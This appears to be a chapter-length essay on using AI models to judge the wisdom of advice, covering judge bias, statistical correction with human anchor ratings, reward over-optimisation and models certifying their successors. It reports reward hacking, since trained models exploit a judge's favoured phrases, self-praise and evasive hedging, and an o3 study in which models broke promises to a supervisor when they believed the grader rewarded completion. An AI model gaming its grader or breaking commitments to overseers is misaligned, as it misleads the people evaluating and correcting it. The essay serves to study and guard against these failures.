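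But random errors would not make a judge choose the same side 59 times out of 60. That result requires either a real difference in quality or a feature that the newer texts share and the judge overrates. If no text in the validation set has the feature, validation can't reveal the bias. For example, a validation set of blunt advice from older chatbots might not include any reply that mentions everyone's feelings in its first paragraph, so it couldn't show whether the judge overrates such replies.

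A candidate that is better than the judge will be right on some questions the judge gets wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Candidate A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while candidate B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks every extra right answer as a mistake, so it gives A 95 and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

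High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench. If a judge agreed with the truth that often, its errors could still raise one candidate's score by up to 15 points and lower another's by 15, so without further assumptions it could reliably rank only candidates more than 30 points apart. The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, it ranked the models almost perfectly.

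*JudgeBench* starts from the concern that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat judges as useful for only a limited time and call making them last "future-proofing". A pass on the Alternative Annotator Test also applies only to replies like those in the sample, so a developer with a better candidate model needs new human ratings.

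### Correcting a judge with anchor ratings

Those fresh ratings can do more than show whether the judge is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Applied to a model judge, the method has people score a random sample of the candidate's replies and the judge score all of them:

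estimate = judge's average on the unrated replies + average of (human score − judge's score) on the anchor replies

The second term measures the average difference between the judge and people and removes it. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier.

Suppose a candidate has written 10,200 replies and people score 200 of them on the Berlin scale, with an average of 4.9. The judge gives those 200 an average of 5.5 and the other 10,000 an average of 5.4. It scored the 200 anchor replies 0.6 points too high, so the estimate for the candidate is 5.4 − 0.6, or 4.8. This is slightly below the people's average because the judge scored the anchor replies slightly higher than the rest.

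The benefit is a smaller margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge) / number of anchor replies + variance of judge's scores / number of unrated replies)

If the human scores have a variance of 1.44, the judge's scores have a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.6, the variance of their difference is 1.44 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 1.2 × 1, which equals 1. The margin is then 0.14 points, compared with 0.17 for the human ratings alone.

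With a weak judge, this basic version can be worse than using no judge. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight chosen from the data, which falls towards zero when the scores are uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.71, which gives an estimate of 4.83 and a margin of 0.13. Reaching that margin without the judge would have taken about 309 human ratings.

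When the judge has scored far more replies than people have, the share of human ratings it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its scores and theirs. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, and one of 0.3 saves 9%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends this rule to comparisons between two systems. The relevant correlation is then between differences in score, so the judge should prefer a reply by a wide margin when people do. If the story judge had simply added half a point to every reasoning model's story, the readers' ratings would have removed the error. But the judge would have saved ratings only if its scores also tracked which pairs the readers found furthest apart.

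The correction works only if the anchor replies represent the replies the developer wants to assess, so ratings of last year's chatbot can't correct a judge's scores for this year's. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge must also be independent of the anchor ratings. A developer who has rewritten the judge's prompt until its scores matched 200 ratings needs different ratings to correct them.

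Very small samples are risky too, because they give a poor estimate of the best weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the refined method beats human ratings alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is at least 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of anchor ratings. The minimum correlation is 0.33 with 11 anchor ratings and 0.1 with 102. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of anchor ratings in advance.

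For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative that builds the judge's rates of true and false passes into the estimate. Neither method corrects individual verdicts, so the developer learns the candidate's average score more precisely but still doesn't know whether the judge was right about the reply to Joyce.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half

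Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any correction of this kind could save. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every reply either passes or fails, and the human labels are the truth.
- The judge also gives a pass or a fail, and the developer knows nothing about its errors beyond what the labelled sample shows.
- The labelled replies are a random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average whatever errors the judge makes.
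- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate passes.

The last assumption means that the judge is no more accurate than the candidate. Under these conditions, even unlimited verdicts from the judge help no more than doubling the number of human labels would. The developer can therefore reduce the number of human labels it needs by at most half.

The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The refined form of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the number of verdicts is unlimited. The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half.

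Suppose a candidate model writes 100 replies, of which 90 are good. If the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, at least 10 of its verdicts are wrong. Its errors do least harm if it fails all 10 bad replies and 10 good ones. The developer can then trust every pass, but only half of the 20 fails are right. People still have to find out how many of those 20 replies are bad, and the candidate's score depends entirely on that number.

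To turn this into a bound, let b be the share of replies that are good, and t the chance that a reply is good given the judge's verdict. In the example, t is 1 for the 80 replies that passed and 0.5 for the 20 that failed. The average of t(1 − t) measures the uncertainty that remains after the judge's verdict, and b(1 − b) measures the uncertainty before it:

ρ² = 1 − average of t(1 − t) / [b(1 − b)] = 1 − 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.44

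So this judge saves at most 44% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, the average of t(1 − t) is at least (1 − b) / 2. Substituting this into the formula gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1 / (2b). This bound approaches one half as the candidate's accuracy, b, approaches 1.

Many judges save far fewer labels. A judge that passes 95% of replies at random saves none, even if it often agrees with people by chance. Savings are also small when the candidate model is right on every question the judge gets right, as the judge's successor might be. In that case, a judge that marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers can save at most a ninth of the labels.

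The theorem also shows how much a developer could gain if judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the candidate, the developer could need as few as a quarter of the labels it would need without the judge. With a tenth as many errors, it could need as few as a twentieth.

In tests, the savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the labels' value. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped, but Llama 3.1 405B still didn't double the labels' value when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

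### From right answers to wise advice

A developer could fit wisdom into this framework by asking whether human raters would give a reply at least 5 on the Berlin wisdom scale. The first part of the proof then applies, because it holds for any pass-or-fail label. If the developer keeps the full 1-to-7 scores, the squared correlation still determines how much prediction-powered inference reduces the need for human ratings, but the proof that no other unbiased method can do better covers only pass-or-fail labels.

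The second part is harder to carry over. On an exam, a judge's error rate and a candidate's error rate measure roughly the same ability. With advice, the candidate's pass rate depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. If nearly every reply passes, the judge will probably agree with people less often than the candidate passes, and the theorem applies. If the developer raises the mark until half the replies pass, any judge that agrees with people more than half the time no longer meets the theorem's condition, even though neither model is any wiser. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a judge less wise than the candidate can save at most half the human ratings.

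Escaping the condition would bring little benefit if judges' agreement with experts on advice stays low. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 64% of the time. If GPT-4 and the psychologists each chose the two sides about equally often, the correlation between their verdicts was about 0.28, and a correction based on GPT-4's verdicts would save only about 8% of the psychologists' work.

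Disagreement among people also limits how many human ratings a judge can save. Even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.7 with a single rater in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*. If ratings of wisdom are similarly reliable and one person scores each reply, such a judge could save only about half of the ratings. It could save a larger share if several people scored each reply, but the developer would then need more ratings to begin with.

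All of this treats human ratings as the truth. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any imperfect evaluator, including crowd workers, whose labels add little compared with true ones when the workers are less accurate than the candidate. In finance, a developer can replace crowd workers with experts who know the answer, but nobody knows the answer for Joyce. If her raters prefer a budget and a list of steps, they will mark down advice to ring her son first. If a judge rightly rated that advice higher, prediction-powered inference would then correct its average score to match theirs.

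## What happens when models are trained on a judge's ratings?

Training a candidate on a biased judge's scores changes the candidate's advice, because training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common, whatever the reason for their high scores. If a developer only uses the judge to measure the candidate, the score is wrong but the advice stays the same.

Suppose a judge adds half a point to any reply to Joyce that includes the sentence "I can't know everything about your family". If one reply in 20 includes it, the bias raises the candidate's average score by only 0.025 points. If each round of training then multiplies the odds of the sentence appearing by 1.5, it appears in 75% of replies after 10 rounds and 96% after 15. After 15 rounds, the bias raises the average by almost half a point, although the judge still adds the same amount to each reply that includes the sentence.

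### The training loop

1. The candidate writes several replies to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The judge scores each reply, often against a rubric.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt.
4. It adjusts the candidate so that above-average replies become more probable and below-average ones less probable.
5. The adjusted candidate writes new replies, and the loop repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

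Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, which calculates how strongly to reinforce each reply:

advantage = (reply's score − average score for the prompt) / standard deviation of those scores

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a slight bias. If four replies to Joyce score 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2, the last has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores were 2, 2, 2 and 6. When the replies are about equally good, as decent advice often is, a bias of 0.2 points can determine which one the program reinforces.

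### Models that judge themselves

The candidate can also be its own judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B, after training it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the best answer over the worst. The new version wrote and graded the next set of answers.

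| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at judging, even though the new training pairs contained no examples of grading. It is less clear how much its answers improved. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments and were not corrected for length, so a bias toward longer answers may explain part of the gain. People also preferred the later versions by a growing margin in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though the people doing the rating were the researchers themselves.

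*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controlled length by choosing the shortest answer as the winner when several scored near the top. The model, Llama 3 8B, also compared pairs of its own judgments and learned from the ones it rated higher. After four rounds, its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters.

However, the model became a worse judge. When two judgments gave different scores, it increasingly preferred the more generous one, and after the first round it did so 98% of the time. Two rounds of this training raised the average score it gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though the answers still came from the original model. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

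Later systems replaced the single mark with a rubric for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question, with negative weights for common mistakes. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the candidate grades itself against such criteria, though the researchers tested this only on medical conversations. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the candidate writes the rubrics for its own further training.

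Of these systems, *PERM* (2026) is the closest to advice-giving. It trains models to be empathetic. Model judges give three scores, including one for whether the person seeking support would feel understood. *PERM* combines them using the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any score is low. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. A developer could use the same formula to approximate the Berlin rule that a wise response must score high on every criterion. *PERM* also penalises artificially wordy replies.

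### Reward over-optimisation

Early in training, the judge's score and the quality of the replies usually rise together. Reward over-optimisation begins when raising the judge's score further makes the replies worse. A developer who watches only that score can't detect this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made it visible by using a second model as the "gold standard" in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that describes the gain in gold-standard score:

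gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak, whatever the constants are. The 2024 study found that the same formula fits DPO, the method Yuan and colleagues used, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

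Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar curve when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the score from GPT-4o-mini had risen to 72% and the score from Claude had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

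A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would not produce this pattern, because the two curves would then rise and fall together. Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers do seem to have gotten worse. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

A better judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked training judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

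But the rubric was also flawed. With it, the panel of three models preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 86% of medical prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault.

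### Which biases training finds first

A judge's biases are hard to separate in ordinary training, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, which could be particular words, a certain format, or phrases of blessing or self-praise. The candidate learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs.

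In the medical runs, this began at step 68 for blessings, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise. Training first exploited the features that had already been more common in successful replies. In the first 60 steps, blessings were about as common in successful replies as in unsuccessful ones, but the odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high in successful replies. The researchers suggest that the ordinary score may have done little to encourage self-praise, so the candidate took longer to learn this way of raising its rating.

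Self-praise was slow to appear but did the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Humble and balanced wording is probably more like the blessings than the self-praise. Good advice often admits uncertainty and mentions other people's feelings, so if a judge slightly overrates such wording, the model may learn to exploit that bias early in training. The bias would also be hard to notice, because the advice might really be improving at first.

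### Siding with the grader

A candidate that has picked up a judge's favourite phrases may use them everywhere, but one that has learned to work out what its grader wants can change its behaviour when it believes the grader has changed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

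They trained two copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
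|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished made the model break promises more often, by 16 points early in training and 78 points late. Four versions of o3 showed a similar trend on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, the results changed little over training.

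The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was unclear on some of them, so a model trained on advice might behave differently. Still, the evidence shows why good scores from a wisdom judge can be ambiguous. Whenever the judge's ratings are sound, a candidate that has learned to advise well and one that has learned to satisfy wisdom judges would write the same replies.

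A developer could adapt the experiment to separate them. One copy of the candidate would learn that graders reward balance while users want a clear recommendation, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies gave Joyce the kind of advice they had learned graders reward, the developer would have reason to distrust the candidate's wisdom scores.

### What a wisdom judge would select for

A rubric for Joyce's dilemma might give points for admitting uncertainty, mentioning her son's feelings, treating both options fairly and recognising that people's values differ. Training on it would probably help at first. The firm candidate would start to consider the son, and might stop assuming that Joyce should keep the business.

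Soon nearly every reply would contain the rewarded phrases. The phrases would then give no advantage, since GRPO rewards only differences between replies to the same prompt. If the judge can also tell good reasoning from bad, the reasoning should keep improving. Otherwise, the remaining differences in score may come from extra caveats, more points of view and greater length.

A clear recommendation could even lower a reply's rating. A reply that tells Joyce to stay put until her son asks for help may lose points for balance, while one that lists the merits of both choices and leaves the decision to her would not. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar result in legal reasoning, where rewarding surface features meant that avoiding an answer earned as much reward as giving the right one. Adding a reward for correct answers would make the right answer score higher, but this wouldn't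 work for Joyce's dilemma because it has no correct answer.

After enough training, the reply to Joyce might start with praise for her thoughtfulness and a disclaimer that the model can't know her family. It would mention her son, the children and their mother, list four considerations for each option, and end with a question about what feels right to her. A judge could find evidence of every criterion in this reply, but it wouldn't help Joyce decide what to do. The Berlin raters would mark it down for using uncertainty as an excuse not to decide.

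Parts of this reply have already appeared in training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained on a small judge's scores produced very long replies, repeated affirmations and unnecessary clarifying questions. Blocking some of these tricks led to new ones. In an example from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), someone tells a counselling model about having ice cream with his wife after her dentist's appointment, and the model answers, "I love how you framed it".

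Clarifying questions are the most awkward case. The questioning reply to Joyce asks whether her son wants her to come, because the answer would change the advice. A candidate trained on a judge that rates questions highly might ask the same thing only because questions score well, and the judge would receive identical text.

Better criteria can help. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model check rubrics for criteria that an evasive answer could pass, including those that reward hedging. It also rejects criteria that only forbid something, since a reply that says nothing would satisfy them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics put too little weight on faults, which seems to conflict with this rule, but a developer can often restate a fault as a positive requirement. "Acknowledges uncertainty" could become "recommends a next step and names a fact that would change the recommendation". A candidate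 might learn a template for that too, but Joyce could at least use the resulting advice.

The judge also has to check that the reply does what it claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely asserted their own correctness, and revised the prompt to make the judge quote supporting text. In Joyce's case, the sentence "I have weighed everyone's interests" would get no credit unless the judge could quote the part of the reply that weighs them.

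### Withheld judges, early stopping and human checks

The simplest safeguard is to keep at least one judge out of training and have it grade the replies at regular intervals. Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. detected the decline this way. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the tricks that worked on the training judge were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used in training.

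A judge withheld from training should not rely on the training rubric alone, because the panel noticed the fall in overall quality only when it judged without a rubric. The withheld judge may also share the training judge's biases. If both overrate balanced wording, their scores will keep rising as the advice gets worse.

Once the withheld judge's score starts to fall, the developer can stop training and return to the best version. Yang and colleagues would have avoided losing about 3 points on medical questions and more than 21 on science by stopping at the peak. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score did not show when to stop, since it peaked at or near the end every time.

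They also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no other judge. The candidate writes replies with the rubric, and a program compares how probable those replies are under the candidate with and without it. The difference shrinks as the candidate absorbs the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But it can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the candidate has absorbed it. With the stronger training judge, the signal kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

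Other methods are meant to delay the decline. Yang and colleagues randomly left out up to half the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would be rewarded every time. In the last third of training, this raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The best score during training hardly changed on medical questions, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. In the 2022 scaling-law study, penalising a model for moving away from its original replies did not measurably improve gold-standard quality.

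There is less direct evidence for fresh human checks, because these recent studies tracked quality during training with stronger models instead of people. The case for them is that the self-trained judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lost some of its agreement with people as training continued, and that each round of training makes earlier anchor ratings less representative of what the candidate now writes.

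A developer could therefore have people rate 200 new replies at each of several points in training. If individual ratings on the Berlin scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between the averages of two such samples has a margin of error of about 0.24 points. If the judge's average rises from 5.4 to 5.9 between two checks while the human average falls from 4.8 to 4.5, the human average has fallen by slightly more than the margin of error, and the developer should go back to the earlier version.

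The raters should not see the judge's scores or the training rubric, and some should rate long-term benefit as well as overall quality. Even then, the raters may share the judge's preference for soothing phrases. If the developer retrains the judge on the new ratings, those ratings become part of the training loop, so the next check needs ratings that neither model has been trained on.

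## Can a model of uncertain judgment certify the judgment of its successor?

A developer that has trained a model to give better advice can use that model to rate the next one. The later model is a successor if the developer selects, trains or approves it partly on those ratings. The successor may then judge the model after it, and within a few generations the case for every model's good judgment depends on another model's ratings.

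### The circle

Call three generations A, B and C. B has judged C's replies to Joyce and to thousands of other people, and rated them as wise. The case against relying on that verdict has seven steps:

1. B's verdict gives the developer a good reason to trust C's advice only if the developer has a good reason to trust B's judgment.
2. The developer's reason to trust B's judgment is that A approved B.
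3. A's approval is a good reason only if the developer has a good reason to trust A's judgment.
4. The only reasons for trusting A are of the same kind: approval by an earlier model, by A itself or by models with similar training.
5. A chain of such approvals either starts with a model that nobody checked or leads back to a model already in the chain.
6. Neither gives the developer a good reason to trust A.
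7. The developer therefore has no good reason to trust B's verdict on C.

This chain of approvals is nearly circular when the models are alike. B learned partly from A's ratings, and both learned from much the same text, so using A to judge B is a little like checking a source against itself. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to asking a man whether he is honest. His answer wouldn't settle the question, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

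Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because A has usually approved B's advice and not B's judging. A model can get better at giving advice without getting better at judging it. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model's answers improved while its judging got worse.

Philosophers have mostly argued about premise 1. Developers can do more about premise 4, by finding evidence that doesn't come from models.

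### What a circular argument can still support

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the same difficulty for sense perception. To show that sight is reliable, someone could list many things people have seen, such as a goldfinch outside a window, and look again to check each one. If 97% of the sightings are correct, sight has a good record, but the person relied on sight to establish that record.

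Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, where the conclusion is one of the premises. "Sight is reliable" isn't on the list of sightings. The person relies on it only in practice, by trusting the second look. Alston calls this epistemic circularity and argues that it doesn't make the reasoning worthless. On many theories of knowledge, people are justified in believing what they see unless they have a reason not to, without first proving that sight is reliable. They are then justified in believing the items on the list, which support the conclusion. If the same were true of model judges, premise 1 would be false, and B's verdicts could count as evidence before anyone had established that B judges well.

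This defence is of limited use to the developer. Alston conceded in a later book that a crystal-ball gazer could use it too, since if gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is. The argument therefore can't distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. He also accepted that it can't rationally convince anyone who really doubts the conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too. This hardly matters for people who already trust their eyes, but a developer certifies a model largely to persuade people who don't yet trust the judge, such as a regulator or Joyce.

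Developers also have specific reasons to doubt model judges, which have favoured longer answers, cheerful answers and their own. Alston's defence covers only beliefs that nobody has a good reason to question. Once someone has such a reason, more evidence from the same source can't remove it, according to an argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man who suspects that his colour vision is faulty can't settle the question by looking at more colours.

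Nobody can check perception without using perception at some point. Alston calls such sources basic. A model judge isn't basic, since people can rate the same advice. Human judgment about advice may well be basic, because the main way to check one person's sense of what is wise is to ask other people. Alston concludes that nobody can justify every premise by argument, so every check relies on something unchecked. A developer can't avoid that, but it can base its chain of checks on human judgment, which people have to rely on anyway, rather than on a model judge, which is new and has known biases.

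Philosophers still disagree about how much Alston's defence achieves. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular justification has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

### Tests that a judge can fail

A circular test can still provide some evidence if a bad judge might fail it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of a test that no source could fail. Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and records that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

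A developer makes Roxanne's mistake by having B label replies as wise or unwise and then testing whether B can tell the two apart. Using A's labels is only slightly better if B was trained to reproduce A's ratings.

B could fail a different test, in which it judges the same replies again after someone has reworded the dilemmas without changing the facts. Tests of this kind are much better at exposing a bad judge than at certifying a good one. If 100 of 200 judges are sound, and 95 of the sound judges and 76 of the unsound ones give consistent verdicts, then 171 pass. Passing raises the chance that a judge is sound only from 50% to 56% (95 of 171). Of the 29 that fail, only 5 are sound, so failing lowers the chance to 17%.

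### Shared blind spots

Suppose 20 of every 100 replies from C are unwise, and B approves all the wise replies and some of the unwise ones. The table compares a judge that approves a fifth of the unwise replies with one that shares C's blind spot and approves four-fifths of them.

| Out of 100 replies | Judge misses a fifth | Judge misses four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Unwise replies | 20 | 20 |
| Unwise replies the judge rejects | 16 | 4 |
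| Unwise replies that slip through | 4 | 16 |
| Replies the judge approves | 84 | 96 |
| Share of approved replies that are unwise | 4.8% | 16.7% |

The developer sees only the number of approved replies, and by that measure C looks better with the worse judge.

The blind spot can also make the developer choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival to C gives unwise advice in only 10% of cases, but makes mistakes that B usually detects. B rejects 8 of the rival's replies and only 4 of C's, so the developer chooses C even though it gives unwise advice twice as often.

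B's miss rate on C may be much higher than it was on older models, because selection and training remove the faults that the judge notices and leave the others. If a model gives 20 unwise replies in 100, and B catches 16 of them and misses 4, a round of training might remove three-quarters of the kind B catches. After two such rounds, the 16 have fallen to 1, but the 4 that B misses remain. B's miss rate has risen from a fifth to four-fifths, although B hasn't changed. The advice has improved, since only 5 replies are unwise instead of 20. But B rejects just one reply in 100, and the developer could easily conclude that almost nothing is left to fix.

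The error correlations found on other tasks suggest that a judge and its successor could share many blind spots about advice.

### How a chain of comparisons can drift

A developer might avoid absolute scores and ask only whether each model is better than the last. Small errors can still add up from one comparison to the next, even though this approach seems safer.

Suppose each new model's replies contain one more caveat and one more point of view than its predecessor's, and each model judges its successor. The judge has learned from replies like its own, so it treats its own level of balance as normal and slightly more as an improvement. It rates its successor 0.1 points higher than itself on the Berlin scale. Human readers find the replies a little less useful with each new model and would rate each one 0.15 points lower than the last.

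| Successor | Total gain according to the judges | Average human rating | Fall since the previous model | Fall since the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | +0.2 | 4.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third | +0.3 | 4.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Eighth | +0.8 | 3.80 | 0.15 | 1.20 |

People rated the original model 5.0. After eight generations, the judges' comparisons add up to a gain of 0.8 points, but people would report a loss of 1.2 points.

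Even with human ratings, the developer may miss this if it compares only neighbouring generations. With 200 ratings of each model, the margin of error is again about 0.24 points. Each fall of 0.15 points is within that margin, so the developer could reasonably dismiss it as noise eight times in a row.

Comparing every model with the original solves the problem without requiring more ratings. The second successor has fallen by 0.30 points, slightly more than the margin, and the third by 0.45, nearly twice the margin.

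The raters' standards may also change, so comparing new scores with the original average of 5.0 isn't enough. People who read chatbot advice every day might come to expect more caveats, or lose patience with them. The raters should score some of the original model's replies again, mixed in with the new ones and without knowing which are which. If the developer can still run the original model, it can also have both models answer new dilemmas, since later models may have seen the old ones in training.

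A fixed anchor exposes change but doesn't show that the change is bad, since the raters' own judgment may be poor.

### Zen lineages

People have certified one another's wisdom for centuries. In Zen Buddhism, a student trains with a teacher for years, with thousands of hours of meditation, instruction in ethics, and practice that the teacher watches and corrects. In a ceremony called *jukai*, the student vows to live ethically. Later, a teacher who considers the student wise and capable enough may grant dharma transmission, which includes permission to teach. The new teacher can eventually do the same for others, which has produced lineages hundreds of years long.

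The practice assumes that people easily deceive themselves about their own wisdom, so someone else has to recognise it. Those best able to do so are people already recognised as wise. This is circular in the same way as with A, B and C, but a Zen teacher has some advantages over a model judge. The teacher observes the student's behaviour over years, while B may see a single reply to Joyce. Teacher and student also have similar minds, so the teacher may recognise a mistake from experience. And the teacher relies on intuition rather than a scoring guide, which gives the student fewer outward signs to imitate.

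A developer probably couldn't automate this kind of certification. Training normally needs a signal that a program can measure, and a candidate could learn to imitate what is measured without becoming wiser. Models also differ from people, so a method that depends on similar minds may not work on them. A developer could try to train one model with a Zen teacher who was willing to vouch for it. If that worked, the model could then assess many others with little extra effort, but any mistake in the teacher's assessment would spread to all of them.

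A long lineage of teachers and students does not prove that wisdom has been passed down, because teachers who passed on only the manner of a wise person would also leave an unbroken line of approved students.

Relying on intuition has a drawback too, because outsiders can't check the verdict. The philosopher David Manley raises a related worry in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, asking whether we want systems whose insights seem deep and win people's trust without transparent reasoning behind them. Giving a model judge explicit criteria makes its verdicts easier to question but also easier to game.

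### Why wisdom resists evaluation

Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, one of the winning essays in that competition, considers training a model directly on people's ratings of wisdom and calls wisdom "extremely hard to evaluate". Its reasons apply to any judge, human or model. People disagree about what wisdom is, and confirming that someone has it usually means watching them in many kinds of situation over a long time. Evaluators also easily impose assumptions on a situation without noticing. A rater might assume, for example, that Joyce's son wants her help, and never ask whether a reply should have questioned it.

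Leong adds that the wording of a question about wisdom is especially likely to reveal what the person asking believes. If Joyce writes that she "can't just abandon" her son, a candidate can infer which answer would please her, and a judge may mistake agreement with her for understanding.

Ambiguous advice causes another problem. One person may rate a reply as wise because they read it sensibly, while another reads it differently and does something foolish. "Put your family first" could mean that Joyce should ring her son tonight or that she should sell her business. A judge that supplies the sensible reading itself will credit the candidate for it.

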